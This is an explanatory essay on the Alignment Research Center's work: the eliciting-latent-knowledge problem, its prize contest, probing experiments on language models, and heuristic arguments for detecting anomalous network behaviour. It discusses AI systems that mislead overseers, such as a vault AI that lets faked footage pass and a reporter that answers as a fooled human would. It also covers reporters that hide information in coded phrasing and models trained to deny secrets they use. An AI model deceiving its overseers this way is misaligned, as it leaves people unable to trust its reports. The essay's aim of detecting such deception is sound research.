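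Christiano answered that search was badly outperforming design in AI, so he would prepare for the worst that search might produce and fall back on design if the problem looked hopeless. Another commenter, who was studying a hand-written learning algorithm, doubted that design would help much, because inaccessible information was a problem for designed systems too. Programmers may understand every line of a learning algorithm and still not know what it has learned from a book.

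So Christiano stayed with search, and the overseer in his scheme still trained the model by scoring its outputs. But the accuracy of those scores now depended on whether the model's computation contained relevant knowledge that the overseer lacked, and Christiano had no method for finding that out.

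## Eliciting latent knowledge

In December 2021, ARC published *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report on the problem Christiano had been unable to solve. The problem, which the report named eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), is how to train a model to report what it knows about the world, even where nobody can check the answer. Knowledge is latent when a model uses it to make predictions but doesn't state it. The report doesn't solve ELK. It works through a series of proposals and the arguments that defeated them, shifting its focus from the model's outputs to the computation behind them.

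### The diamond in the vault

The main example is a vault that protects a diamond. The vault's sensors and machinery are too complicated for its owner to operate, so an AI operates them. The core of this AI is a *predictor*, a network that uses recent camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will record next. As in Christiano's earlier example of the faked cameras, the AI carries out the actions whose predicted video people would rate highest.

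Some sequences of actions are too complicated for anybody to follow. One might trap a thief, while another might let the thief leave with the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The video shows a diamond on its pedestal in both cases, so both sequences get the same rating. The owner could install more cameras, including some that watch the others. Christiano and colleagues didn't want to depend on this because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat it, and the owner would be in a permanent contest with their own security system.

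ARC's alternative starts from the fact that the predictor's forecast included the faked footage. Something in its internal state must have reflected the tampering, since otherwise it would have predicted an empty pedestal. If the raters could ask whether the diamond was really there and get the answer this internal state implied, they could reject the plan without knowing how the trick worked.

ARC restricted itself to plain questions of this kind and set aside harder ones, such as whether a diamond is still the same diamond after someone has replaced its atoms one by one over many years. It also had no definition of "know", so it looked for failures where nobody would dispute that the model knew better. Christiano and colleagues thought plain questions might be enough for safety, since an AI that reliably kept people alive and able to think could leave the harder questions to them.

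### Two reporters with the same score

ARC adds a *reporter*, a component trained to read the predictor's internal state and answer people's questions in ordinary language. The obvious way to train it is on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and people watch the video and the actions, then answer only the questions they are sure about. Gradient descent fits the reporter to their answers. The hope is that it will also answer honestly when the plans become too clever for people to follow.

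To see what gradient descent might find, ARC assumed that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, which is a set of variables with arrows showing which directly affect others. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while a person's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

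One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, goes through the predictor's points until it finds the diamond, and converts the position into the person's terms. Another, the *human simulator*, takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, and works out what a person would believe after seeing them. Their answers to the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" would be:

| What happens | What the video shows | Translator | Human simulator | Training label |
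|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief hangs a crooked photograph over the lens and takes it | An obvious photograph | No | No | No |
| A thief fakes the video perfectly and takes it | The diamond | No | Yes | None, because nobody can tell |

Both reporters match every label in the first three rows, so both have zero training loss. The fourth row would distinguish them, but it has no reliable label. If people labelled it anyway, they would put "Yes", and gradient descent would favour the simulator, just as it would favour BAD over the honest M* in Christiano's argument about inaccessible information.

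Human error is a problem because the simulator can copy a mistake that the translator would not make. ARC suggested several ways to reduce such errors, such as penalising an answer only when people are confident that it is wrong. If 10,000 examples were enough to train the translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable. In most of the report, ARC assumes perfect labels and considers how to break the tie between the simulator and the translator.

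### Better labels, and concepts that don't match

One way to get labels for harder cases is to let a person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. Suppose there are a hundred software flaws a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. A watcher thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nothing is wrong. The operator knows which flaw was exploited and supplies the correct label, so a reporter that imitates the watcher gets this case wrong.

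But gradient descent could find a reporter that imitates a more diligent watcher, who checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter would get every training case right but still miss an attack based on a fact no person knows, such as a way of corrupting computer memory under conditions that look harmless.

Amplification and debate could in principle teach people such facts. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that both schemes worked as intended, but still did not think they solved ELK, because gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with far less compute than any process that people can follow. For instance, training a network to predict how proteins fold might take much less compute than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. A competitive method can't use much more compute than it took to train the predictor, so the assistants may run out of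 compute before people understand everything the predictor has learned. The human simulator then imitates a well-assisted person who can still be fooled.

ARC also considered searching for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them predict the video most accurately. But the resulting picture may contain no diamonds or robbers. People who adopted it could predict the footage but could no longer say whether the diamond was in the vault.

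ARC calls this an *ontology mismatch*. An ontology is the set of things and properties someone uses to describe the world. The standard example is a model that represents only atoms, while its owner cares about objects. Christiano and colleagues thought such a clean mismatch was unlikely. They worried more about messy ones, in which parts of a network's reasoning don't correspond to any concept a person would recognise. They pointed out that researchers could already recognise some of the structure inside large language models but couldn't make sense of much of the rest.

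The mismatch makes translation difficult. If the predictor had a variable for the diamond's location, the translator would only have to look it up. The further the predictor's concepts are from human ones, the more work the translator has to do, while the simulator's work stays the same. This difference is a problem for all three penalties below.

### Three ways to break the tie

When two reporters answer the training questions equally well, a developer can add a penalty R(r) that depends on how a reporter r works. Training then minimises

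L(r) + λR(r),

where L is the loss on the questions and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If both reporters have the same L, the one with the smaller R wins.

A penalty on complexity can favor the translator over the simulator, but this advantage may disappear as the predictor grows. The simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world, including how its parts affect one another, while the translator needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms. The human model has a fixed size, but those definitions can grow with the predictor.

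ARC illustrated this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by three simple rules. In the example, people who live in such a grid see only how many cells are on in each large block, and have learned that a certain kind of object moves diagonally at a steady speed. The predictor tracks every cell. The translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up the object, whereas the simulator needs only the rule for how the object moves. The translator has little to store for an object of five cells, but for one of five million the pattern is about a million times as long while the rule of motion is hardly longer, so the penalty selects the simulator when objects are large enough.

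A penalty on computation time is meant to favor the translator, which can use conclusions the predictor has already reached, while the simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question. This penalty can also fail when the predictor is large. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables and an answer depends on one in a thousand of them, the translator must read ten billion variables, and the simulator may need less computation.

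Training would still favor the translator over the simulator if the questions required the simulator to solve very hard problems. A question about the contents of an encrypted message would be hard enough, but the translator would do no better because the predictor can't decrypt the message either. The designer needs questions that are hard for someone who has only watched the video but easy for someone who knows what happened. ARC couldn't describe a reliable source of such questions, but it couldn't rule one out either, and it found this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones.

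A third penalty compares the reporter's answers across many inputs. Suppose that some of the vault's plans repeatedly access one spot in its computer's memory. The predictor has learned that this often corrupts the camera, but people don't know that. When a plan does this, the predictor gives tampering a probability of 49 per cent and a successful defence of the diamond 1 per cent, so the diamond looks safe on camera about half the time. People would give 1 per cent to each.

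The human simulator accepts the predictor's forecast that the diamond will look safe half the time, but explains it as a person would. A person considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations, so the simulator reports each in about 25 per cent of cases and almost never reports both. If the two were independent, it would report both in about 6 per cent of cases. The translator's answers don't show this pattern. People could therefore notice that something was wrong with the simulator's answers and penalise the pattern without knowing about the memory trick.

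ARC's counterexample is a simulator that looks for these telltale patterns and adjusts its answers to remove them. To do so, it has to find where people's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the enormous predictor many times. But a model of intermediate size might reveal the same errors. If the human model has size N, the intermediate one 2N and the predictor 10¹²N, a million runs of the intermediate model take 2 × 10⁶N computation, far less than a translation that has to read a large part of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues called this argument "very far from watertight" and thought some other consistency check might still work.

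None of these counterexamples shows that the penalties would fail on a real network. If somebody had handed ARC a powerful AI with no time to prepare, ARC would have trained many reporters with different penalties and treated a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering.

### Reading a network without understanding it

ELK is a white-box method because its reporter reads the predictor's activations, whereas amplification needed only the model's answers. Christiano and colleagues concluded that they needed information beyond behaviour. When the Alignment Research Center announced a contest in early 2022 in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it told entrants that better data would probably not be enough and that they would have to "open up the black box".

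ELK gave up purely behavioural methods, but it did not require the predictor to be transparent to people or to algorithms. The vault's owner can reject a plan after hearing the reporter answer "No", without understanding how the predictor works. Algorithms don't need to be able to forecast the network's behaviour from its weights, because the reporter reads activations from an actual run.

The report has an appendix on mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations a network performs. If researchers found a neuron that represented the diamond's presence, they could read it directly. The neuron might instead represent "a person would think there is a diamond", though its connections to other neurons might settle which it was. ARC's hard cases are those in which the concept is a very complicated function of the network's internals. A researcher with enough freedom to combine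 neurons can then find almost any structure they are looking for, so they need a rule for telling a real interpretation from an invented one. ARC thought a complete statement of such a rule would be a plausible solution to ELK, because a developer could use it as a training penalty.

ARC considered interpretability and its own approach "extremely closely related". It thought they differed mainly in method, since interpretability researchers study existing networks and hope to scale up what they learn, while ARC wanted a procedure that would succeed regardless of how the predictor worked internally. ARC accepted that people might recognise the right match between a network's concepts and their own once they saw it, just as someone given the code for a simulation of our universe might eventually find the tables and chairs in it. But ARC wanted to specify how people would recognise the match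 and did not find a way to do so.

ARC was most excited about its vaguest approach, which was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent with one another. A good reporter's answers should be consistent. For example, if the diamond is in the vault at ten minutes, it will probably still be there at eleven. The translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's own variables are, whereas the simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that a person would find coherent. An algorithm that could trace the reason for the consistency might tell the two apart. The crudest reason is that the answers agree when the whole system runs on many inputs. A better one might identify a strong connection between two neurons, one for each moment. Christiano and colleagues admitted that they could not say what a reason was. By the end of 2022, ARC was describing one attempt to formalise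 this kind of reasoning as "currently central" to its approach to ELK, and it went on to use such reasons to detect anomalies.

An honest reporter improves the training signal, but a better signal isn't enough to deal with the letter-answering network. Christiano and colleagues still expected the same techniques to help with deceptive alignment, because that problem also requires a developer to make training select one of two networks with the same loss.

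### The prize contest

Christiano gave ELK perhaps a 50 per cent chance of having a solution that worked in every case, and put the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent. To get more people working on it, ARC held a contest in January and February 2022. An entry could win without solving ELK, but it had to survive every counterexample ARC had published.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the first round drew 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000. One of them was Jacob Hilton, who later ran ARC. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports a final total of 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. It had offered $50,000 for a sufficiently promising proposal that it hadn't thought of, or one that took a new idea to defeat, but no proposal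 won that amount.

Most proposals relied on a trait that the translator has and the human simulator lacks. In the largest group of prize-winners, this trait was usefulness to another AI. The translator's answers contain information about the predictor's internal state, while the simulator's contain only what a person could learn from the video. A developer could train a second AI to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and reward the reporter when the guesses are good.

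ARC replied that a reporter can pass on this information in code. It might answer "yes" in one case and "yes, it is" in another, and the second AI would learn what the difference meant. Some entrants prevented this by restricting the form of the answers and checking them against each other. But there are always facts that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. By making up the answers to 20 such yes-or-no questions, a reporter can distinguish about a million internal states while still giving a deceived person's answer about the diamond. ARC considered it a substantial extra assumption that a reporter would do this, so it gave these entries prizes.

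Sam Marks, who won the $20,000 prize in the first round, proposed that the reporter's answers should change smoothly. Suppose a thief takes one second to put a screen in front of the camera, then repeats the theft, halving the time on each attempt. On the tenth attempt, the thief takes 1/512 of a second, and the movement falls between two frames. The translator gives much the same answer on the ninth and tenth attempts, but the simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". ARC answered that the predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting "not" into a sentence barely changes the predictor's state but reverses the meaning, so an honest translator's answers would also change suddenly.

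Several entrants suggested penalising a reporter for reading too much of the predictor's state. They reasoned that the simulator needs the finished video, while the translator can stop as soon as it is clear what happens to the diamond. ARC's counterexample was a thief who first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has rigged the camera, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the thief may still steal it. A reporter that has to read as little as possible can stop there and answer "safe".

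Another group proposed training a reporter for a very simple predictor, where honest translation may be the easiest thing to learn, and then updating the reporter in small steps as the predictor improves. ARC saw this as a version of the optimistic view, common among machine-learning researchers, that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest. In ARC's counterexample, the predictor develops a completely new way of making predictions alongside the old one. The reporter then has to learn a new translation, and simulating a person may be easier to learn.

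ARC said several entries contained ideas or counterexamples it hadn't seen before, but most explored approaches it had already considered. It had underestimated how often different people would arrive at the same proposals. It had a reply to each of the main groups of proposals. One group compressed the predictor's state before the reporter saw it, and ARC was unsure whether its reply to that group was computationally feasible. The entries suggest that a simple test for honesty is hard to find, because an imagined simulator can nearly always be given the trait that the test rewards. They can't show that ELK is impossible, since they were submitted over only about six weeks and ARC judged them against imaginary networks.

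### Experiments on language models

Researchers elsewhere have looked for latent knowledge in real networks. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained copies of eight open models, which had between 410 million and 12 billion weights. They used 12 sets of questions and trained a separate copy of each model on each set, making 96 models. They trained each copy to answer correctly when the question contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition set, for example, the model was trained to accept a sum in Bob's questions only if its first digit was one too high, so it should accept 31 + 24 = 65 and reject 31 + 24 = 55.

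They then trained *probes*, formulas that take a weighted sum of the activations in one layer and output a score for whether a statement is true. They trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions in each set, then tested whether the probes could pick out the true statements among the hardest quarter of Bob's, where the model's answers were unreliable.

The researchers measured how often a probe gave a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would achieve 0.5. A probe trained to follow Bob's mistakes achieved 0.53, one trained on Alice's correct answers achieved 0.87 on her own hard questions, and the best of the transferred probes achieved 0.79 on Bob's. It therefore recovered about

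(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

of the gap, or 75 per cent before rounding. When the test questions were no harder than the training ones, the best method recovered 89 per cent.

This is good news for ELK because the truth and the model's output agree on Alice's questions, so the probes could have learned to track either. They mostly tracked the truth in the middle layers, though they sometimes tracked the output in later layers. The results also varied with the method and the wording. On one model, a probe trained without labels recovered 67 per cent of the gap when all the questions had the same format, and none of it when the format varied.

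Mallen and colleagues used questions with known answers because they had no other way to score the probes. The experiment therefore leaves out the situation ELK is about, where no expert can check the answer. It also leaves out the mismatch between a model's concepts and human ones. The models learned about sums and capital cities from text people wrote, so their concepts may well resemble human ones closely enough for a linear probe to find them. Bob's mistakes also follow a short, fixed rule, which is much cruder than simulating everything a well-assisted person would believe.

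In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues studied models that use a fact but deny knowing it. One model gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another tailored its advice to the user's gender while denying knowing it. A third followed instructions in a simple code and refused to reveal them. The first two had 9 billion weights and the third had 70 billion. When training the first two, the researchers mixed in at least ten times as much unrelated conversation so that the secrets wouldn't stand out unnaturally in the models' activations.

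A smaller language model then tried to guess each secret with the help of various tools. One white-box tool converted activations from the middle of the network into the words they most strongly predicted, and another split them into features that people can label. The white-box tools consistently improved the guesses, but a behavioural trick worked better in all three settings. The tester wrote the opening of the secret-keeping model's reply, such as "My secret is", and let the model finish the sentence.

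This doesn't mean that behavioural methods are enough for ELK. These models could already state their secrets and had only been trained not to, so prompts that bypassed this training often revealed them. Nobody has trained the vault's predictor to connect its internal state with the word "diamond", and it may have no concept that matches the word. Cywiński and colleagues also knew every secret in advance and could tell when a guess was right, whereas the vault's owner has only the reporter's answer and a video that looks fine.

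## Heuristic arguments as a formal language for explanation

ARC's work on ELK stalled partly because nobody could say what counts as the reason for a network's answer. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) looked for an account of reasons in mathematics, where people often have good grounds for believing something they can't prove. Twin primes, such as 11 and 13, are primes that differ by two. When the paper came out that November, nobody had proved that there are infinitely many such pairs, but a few lines of arithmetic made it hard to doubt. The arithmetic treats "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent events until somebody points out a connection. This default is the presumption of independence, and a *heuristic argument* is a derivation that relies on it.

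Mathematicians have long reasoned in this way, and Terence Tao described the default in a 2012 blog post. But they lacked exact rules for judging such arguments, like the rules for checking a proof. Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), found hardly any earlier attempts to write such rules down.

ARC wanted to apply the rules to neural networks. If a formal argument could capture why the predictor forecasts that the vault's camera will show a diamond, an algorithm might tell a safe diamond from a faked video. Filan, who interviewed Mark Xu about the work in 2023, said the hope was to define a "mechanistic anomaly" mathematically. ARC also hoped to estimate the probability of failures too rare to show up in tests.

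### A best guess that can change

A proof checker reads a statement and a supposed proof, and accepts the proof if it is valid. If the proof is invalid, the result doesn't settle whether the statement is true. A *heuristic estimator* always outputs a best guess at a quantity X given a set of arguments π, written G(X | π). The estimator doesn't produce the arguments itself, and its guess can only be as good as they are.

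Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, illustrate this with the square roots of the numbers from 101 to 120. Let Y be the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point. Before anyone works out a digit, each could equally well be anything from 0 to 9, so its expected value is 4.5 and

G(Y | no arguments) = 20 × 4.5 = 90.

A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. With proofs for all twenty digits, G returns the exact answer, 78.

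### Twin primes below one million

Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. At one million, ln x is about 13.8, so a number has roughly a 7.2 per cent chance of being prime. If x and x + 2 are unrelated, both are prime with probability 1/13.8², which gives

1,000,000 / (ln 1,000,000)² ≈ 5,239

pairs below one million.

But x and x + 2 are related, because they are either both odd or both even. Two unrelated numbers would both be odd a quarter of the time, while x and x + 2 are both odd half the time, so the estimate has to double. Multiples of three lower it again. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of three with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, but x and x + 2 do so only if x leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by three, which has probability 1/3. That multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The factors for larger primes get closer and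 closer to 1, and together they come to

2 × 3/4 × 15/16 × 35/36 × … ≈ 1.32.

The estimate rises to about 6,917. Counting the pairs by computer gives 8,169. The estimate is still too low because it applies the density of primes at one million to all the smaller numbers, where primes are more common. Adding up 1/(ln x)² for each x gives 6,247 pairs, and multiplying by 1.32 raises this to 8,248, about 1 per cent too many.

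Sometimes a new argument completely overturns the estimate. The same reasoning predicts 5,239 pairs of primes that differ by *one* and, with probability 1, infinitely many in all. The new argument is that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. A probability of 1 from a heuristic argument therefore accounts for chance, but not for a connection that everybody has missed.

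Such a connection can be hard to find. Christiano and colleagues worked through Fermat's equation a³ + b³ = c³, for which the heuristic argument predicts infinitely many whole-number solutions, about three of them with values up to a million. A search finds none, which would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, so the solutions aren't independent. Careful analysis of this connection shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, and the estimated probability of a solution drops from 1 to 0. For a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, the heuristic correctly predicts infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly. Euler had conjectured that there were none, and Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988.

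### Why not just take samples?

Suppose a program returns +1 or −1 for each of a million inputs, and we want to estimate the sum of its outputs. If we know of no bias toward either value, the default estimate is 0. We then run the program on 1,000 inputs and get +1 every time. If we treat these inputs as a sample and assume the rest behave the same way, we estimate a total of one million. An estimator that works purely by deduction adds the 1,000 known values to a default of 0 for the rest, which gives 1,000.

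Sampling almost certainly gives the closer estimate here, and Christiano, Neyman and Xu accepted that a thousand samples can be more convincing than a heuristic argument. They preferred deduction because the samples show that the program favours +1 without showing why. To get from 1,000 to a million, the deductive estimator needs an argument that identifies what in the program causes the bias. Likewise, an argument that followed the letter-answering network's calculation would have to account for the network's test for the year, which sampling letters from 2026 would miss.

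Deduction can also be much faster than sampling for very small probabilities. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² by sampling takes about 2²⁵⁶ samples, which no computer could collect. For many circuits, a heuristic argument can distinguish them quickly. For example, SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits. If its outputs behave like independent coin flips, the chance that at least one 256-bit input produces all zeros is about 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent.

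The paper had no exact way to distinguish deduction from sampling. Banning random numbers wouldn't rule out sampling, because a program could choose its samples by a fixed rule whose choices look random. ARC later used *mechanistic* for estimates made without assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones.

### Following correlations through a network

An estimator has to keep track of correlations between the values in a circuit. For example, suppose a circuit takes a bit x that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and computes x AND (NOT x). The output is always 0, since x and NOT x can't both be 1. But each is 1 half the time, so the presumption of independence gives a 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 chance that the output is 1.

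The missing information is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Writing E for an average,

E[AB] = E[A] E[B] + Cov(A, B).

Whenever x is 1/2 above its average, NOT x is 1/2 below its own, and vice versa. The covariance is therefore 1/2 × (−1/2) = −1/4, and adding it to the original 1/4 gives 0, which is correct.

*Mean propagation* estimates the average output of a calculation by working forwards from the averages of the inputs, applying the presumption of independence at every step. It adds the averages for a sum, which is exact, and multiplies them for a product, which is exact only if the two factors are uncorrelated. *Covariance propagation* also tracks the variance of each value and the covariance of each pair. For example, if z₁ and z₂ are independent inputs, each drawn from a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1, the two factors of (z₁ +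 z₂)(1 + z₂) have averages 0 and 1, so mean propagation gives 0. But both factors contain z₂, which gives them a covariance of 1, so covariance propagation gives the correct average, 1.

Some relationships don't show up in pairs at all. Flip two fair coins, record each as +1 or −1, and call the results a and b. Let c be their product. Any two of the three are uncorrelated and all the averages are 0, yet abc is always 1. The number that captures this is the third *cumulant*, written κ(X, Y, Z), which is whatever remains of E[XYZ] once the averages and the pairs have been accounted for:

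E[XYZ] = κ(X, Y, Z) + Cov(X, Y) E[Z] + Cov(X, Z) E[Y] + Cov(Y, Z) E[X] + E[X] E[Y] E[Z].

For the coins, every other term on the right is 0, so κ(a, b, c) = 1. Averages and covariances are the first and second cumulants, and larger groups also have cumulants. *Cumulant propagation* carries forward the cumulants of groups up to a chosen size and assumes that the rest are 0. This extends the presumption of independence to larger groups, because it assumes there is no four-way relationship, for example, until someone points one out.

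In a neural network, the procedure starts with the distribution of the inputs, calculates the cumulants of the first layer's values, uses those to calculate the second layer's, and continues to the output. The computation required rises steeply with the order of the cumulants, because a thousand values have a thousand means, about 500,000 variances and covariances, and about 167 million third cumulants. An argument π can therefore be a list of the cumulants worth tracking. Christiano and colleagues reported better estimates on small random circuits and shallow networks when they tracked covariances as well as means. ARC later used the same method as the basis for its estimates for larger random networks.

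Leaving cumulants out can produce nonsense. Suppose X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1, Cov(X, Y) and Cov(Y, Z) are both 0.9, and the list omits Cov(X, Z). Cumulant propagation sets the missing covariance to 0 and estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as

1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2.

The average of a square can't be negative. In this case, a sensible guess for the missing covariance fixes the problem. X and Z both follow Y closely, so they probably follow each other, and guessing 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 raises the answer to 0.42. For larger groups, Christiano and colleagues knew of no repair that avoided an exponential increase in computation. Replacing every negative answer with 0 would have thrown away the information that went into the estimate.

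### What a good estimator would do

The 2022 paper lists six properties that an estimator should have:

- It returns the right answer for a constant.
- It is linear, so that G(aX + bY | π) = a G(X | π) + b G(Y | π).
- It respects proofs. If X is provably at least 0, some argument keeps the estimate from falling below 0, whatever else π contains.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate.
- Neither does repeating or rearranging the arguments.
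- If π gives no reason to think X and Y are related, G(XY | π) = G(X | π) G(Y | π).

Simple estimators can violate these conditions. For example, an estimator could always guess the midpoint between the proven upper and lower bounds. If A and B are two complicated yes-or-no quantities about which nobody can prove anything, this estimator gives each of the four combinations of answers a probability of one half. These probabilities add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination must occur. Cumulant propagation meets every condition except respect for proofs, and the researchers knew of no estimator that met all six.

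They deliberately did not require that more arguments always bring the estimate closer to the truth, although that would be an attractive property. Suppose three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1 and their sum is −1. A valid proof that the first is +1 moves the estimate from 0 to 1, further from the right answer. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can exploit this. If a thousand such numbers add up to 0, showing the estimator only the 500 positive ones raises its estimate to 500.

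Letting an opponent reply doesn't always help. Suppose a third of the terms in a long sum are +2 and the rest are −1, so they average 0. Two debaters take turns revealing one term that favours their own side. Each exchange adds 2 − 1 = 1 to the estimate, so the side arguing for a large total keeps gaining. The estimate can therefore be badly wrong even though neither debater says anything false.

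In the 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues added the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it expected the next argument to raise its estimate, it should have raised the estimate already. In the example of the square roots, before seeing the proof about √101, the estimator should expect its later estimate to be 90, the same as its current one. They call this *iterated estimation*. If Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is part of it, then

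G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

A related property, *error orthogonality*, concerns other quantities. Suppose an estimator tended to guess Y too low whenever its guess for X was high. It could then improve its estimate of Y by adding a multiple of its guess for X. Error orthogonality rules this out. For any parts Π₁ and Π₂ of Π,

G( (Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂ ) = 0.

Both conditions involve applying the estimator to questions about its own output, which makes them awkward to check. A badly designed estimator could also pass the first by treating questions about itself as a special case. So Christiano and colleagues also tried an outside test, which they called accuracy. It requires the estimator's errors over a known distribution of problems to be uncorrelated with chosen predictors, so that, for example, the estimates are not too high on average.

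Even this was difficult. For the expected product of several correlated bell-curve variables, they proved that computing an accurate estimate of a simple linear form is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle. Computer scientists expect no fast method for such problems. Approximate accuracy is easier. They found efficient methods for it under certain assumptions about the predictors, but the general case remained open. By 2024, ARC had a longer specification for a heuristic estimator but still had no program that met it.

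### Counting surprise

A formal language for arguments also needs some way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. One can always "explain" why a circuit gives the same answer on every input by trying them all, but this leaves it just as mysterious that every case worked out. Hilton (2024) proposed a measure called *surprise accounting* in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. It counts in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads and an event of probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p):

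total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its top and bottom halves both read the same inputs, and a last gate combines their results. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE on all 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. An explanation can point out more and more of the pattern:

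| What the explanation points out | Its cost in bits | Chance of TRUE on each input | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also how the NOTs in the two halves correspond | 16 | 0.78125 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also that each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, the result is as surprising as 256 coins all landing heads. Specifying that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four pairs of inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 106.25 bits. Describing the pattern of NOTs adds 15 bits to the explanation and removes 15.08 bits of surprise, so the total barely falls. But together with the pattern of ANDs and ORs, it shows that the bottom half of the circuit always computes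 the opposite of the top half. One of the two halves is therefore always TRUE, which makes their OR always TRUE.

The best explanation here is also a proof, but that isn't always the case. The outputs of a good scrambling function look random, and the best available explanation may be that they behave as if they were random. A network may also have memorised which surname follows "Barack". If no explanation has a lower total surprise than a table of the memorised facts, the table is an acceptable explanation under surprise accounting.

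The counts depend on what else the circuit might have been. Noticing the OR adds one bit to the total only if the alternatives were an AND and an OR with equal probability, and for a real network the alternatives are much less obvious. The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* calls surprise accounting "an informal framework with many missing details". If researchers could fill in those details, a computer could try to minimise the total, and gradient descent could search for explanations much as it searches for weights.

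### Between proof and interpretability

Hilton described ARC's aim as combining formal verification, which produces proofs that a computer can check, with mechanistic interpretability, which produces explanations that people can follow and that are usually open to revision. ARC wanted explanations that a computer can check and use but that remain open to revision.

Hilton's case against relying on proof draws on a project by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, which ARC supported. They trained a small transformer to pick the largest of several numbers, then wrote several proofs that each guaranteed a minimum accuracy. A proof that tries every input gives the exact accuracy but is very long. Shorter proofs use more of the network's structure but guarantee a lower accuracy, because they have to allow for the worst case in every small interaction inside the network, including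 those unrelated to the task. Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the same network that estimated these effects instead of assuming the worst, and its figures came much closer to the real accuracy.

That network is tiny, and proofs get harder as systems grow, because a proof has to rule out every structure that might upset the conclusion. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with fifteen balls on a frictionless table, all starting in the left half and moving in random directions. If the balls move independently, each has almost exactly a 50 per cent chance of being in the left half after 20 seconds. The same short calculation would work for 10²⁰ molecules of gas. A proof for a large system would have to rule out every way the particles might organise themselves, perhaps even into something alive.

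Interpretability researchers already make default assumptions of this kind. They may say that one neuron detects curves because it takes input from another neuron that detects simpler curves. This could be wrong if a third neuron cancelled the signal, but they don't feel obliged to prove that no such neuron exists. ARC would drop the requirement that a person can follow the explanation, which might consist of billions of numbers describing which parts of a network vary together. The network would still be opaque to people, but an algorithm could use the explanation to predict the network's behaviour.

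### No coincidences

The plan assumes that an explanation exists. ARC bases this assumption on an idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked why his colleagues believe so many things they can't prove. For example, most of them expect each digit to appear equally often in π. If 3 made up 11 per cent of the digits, they would look for a reason rather than put it down to chance. Gowers's *no-coincidence principle* is that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

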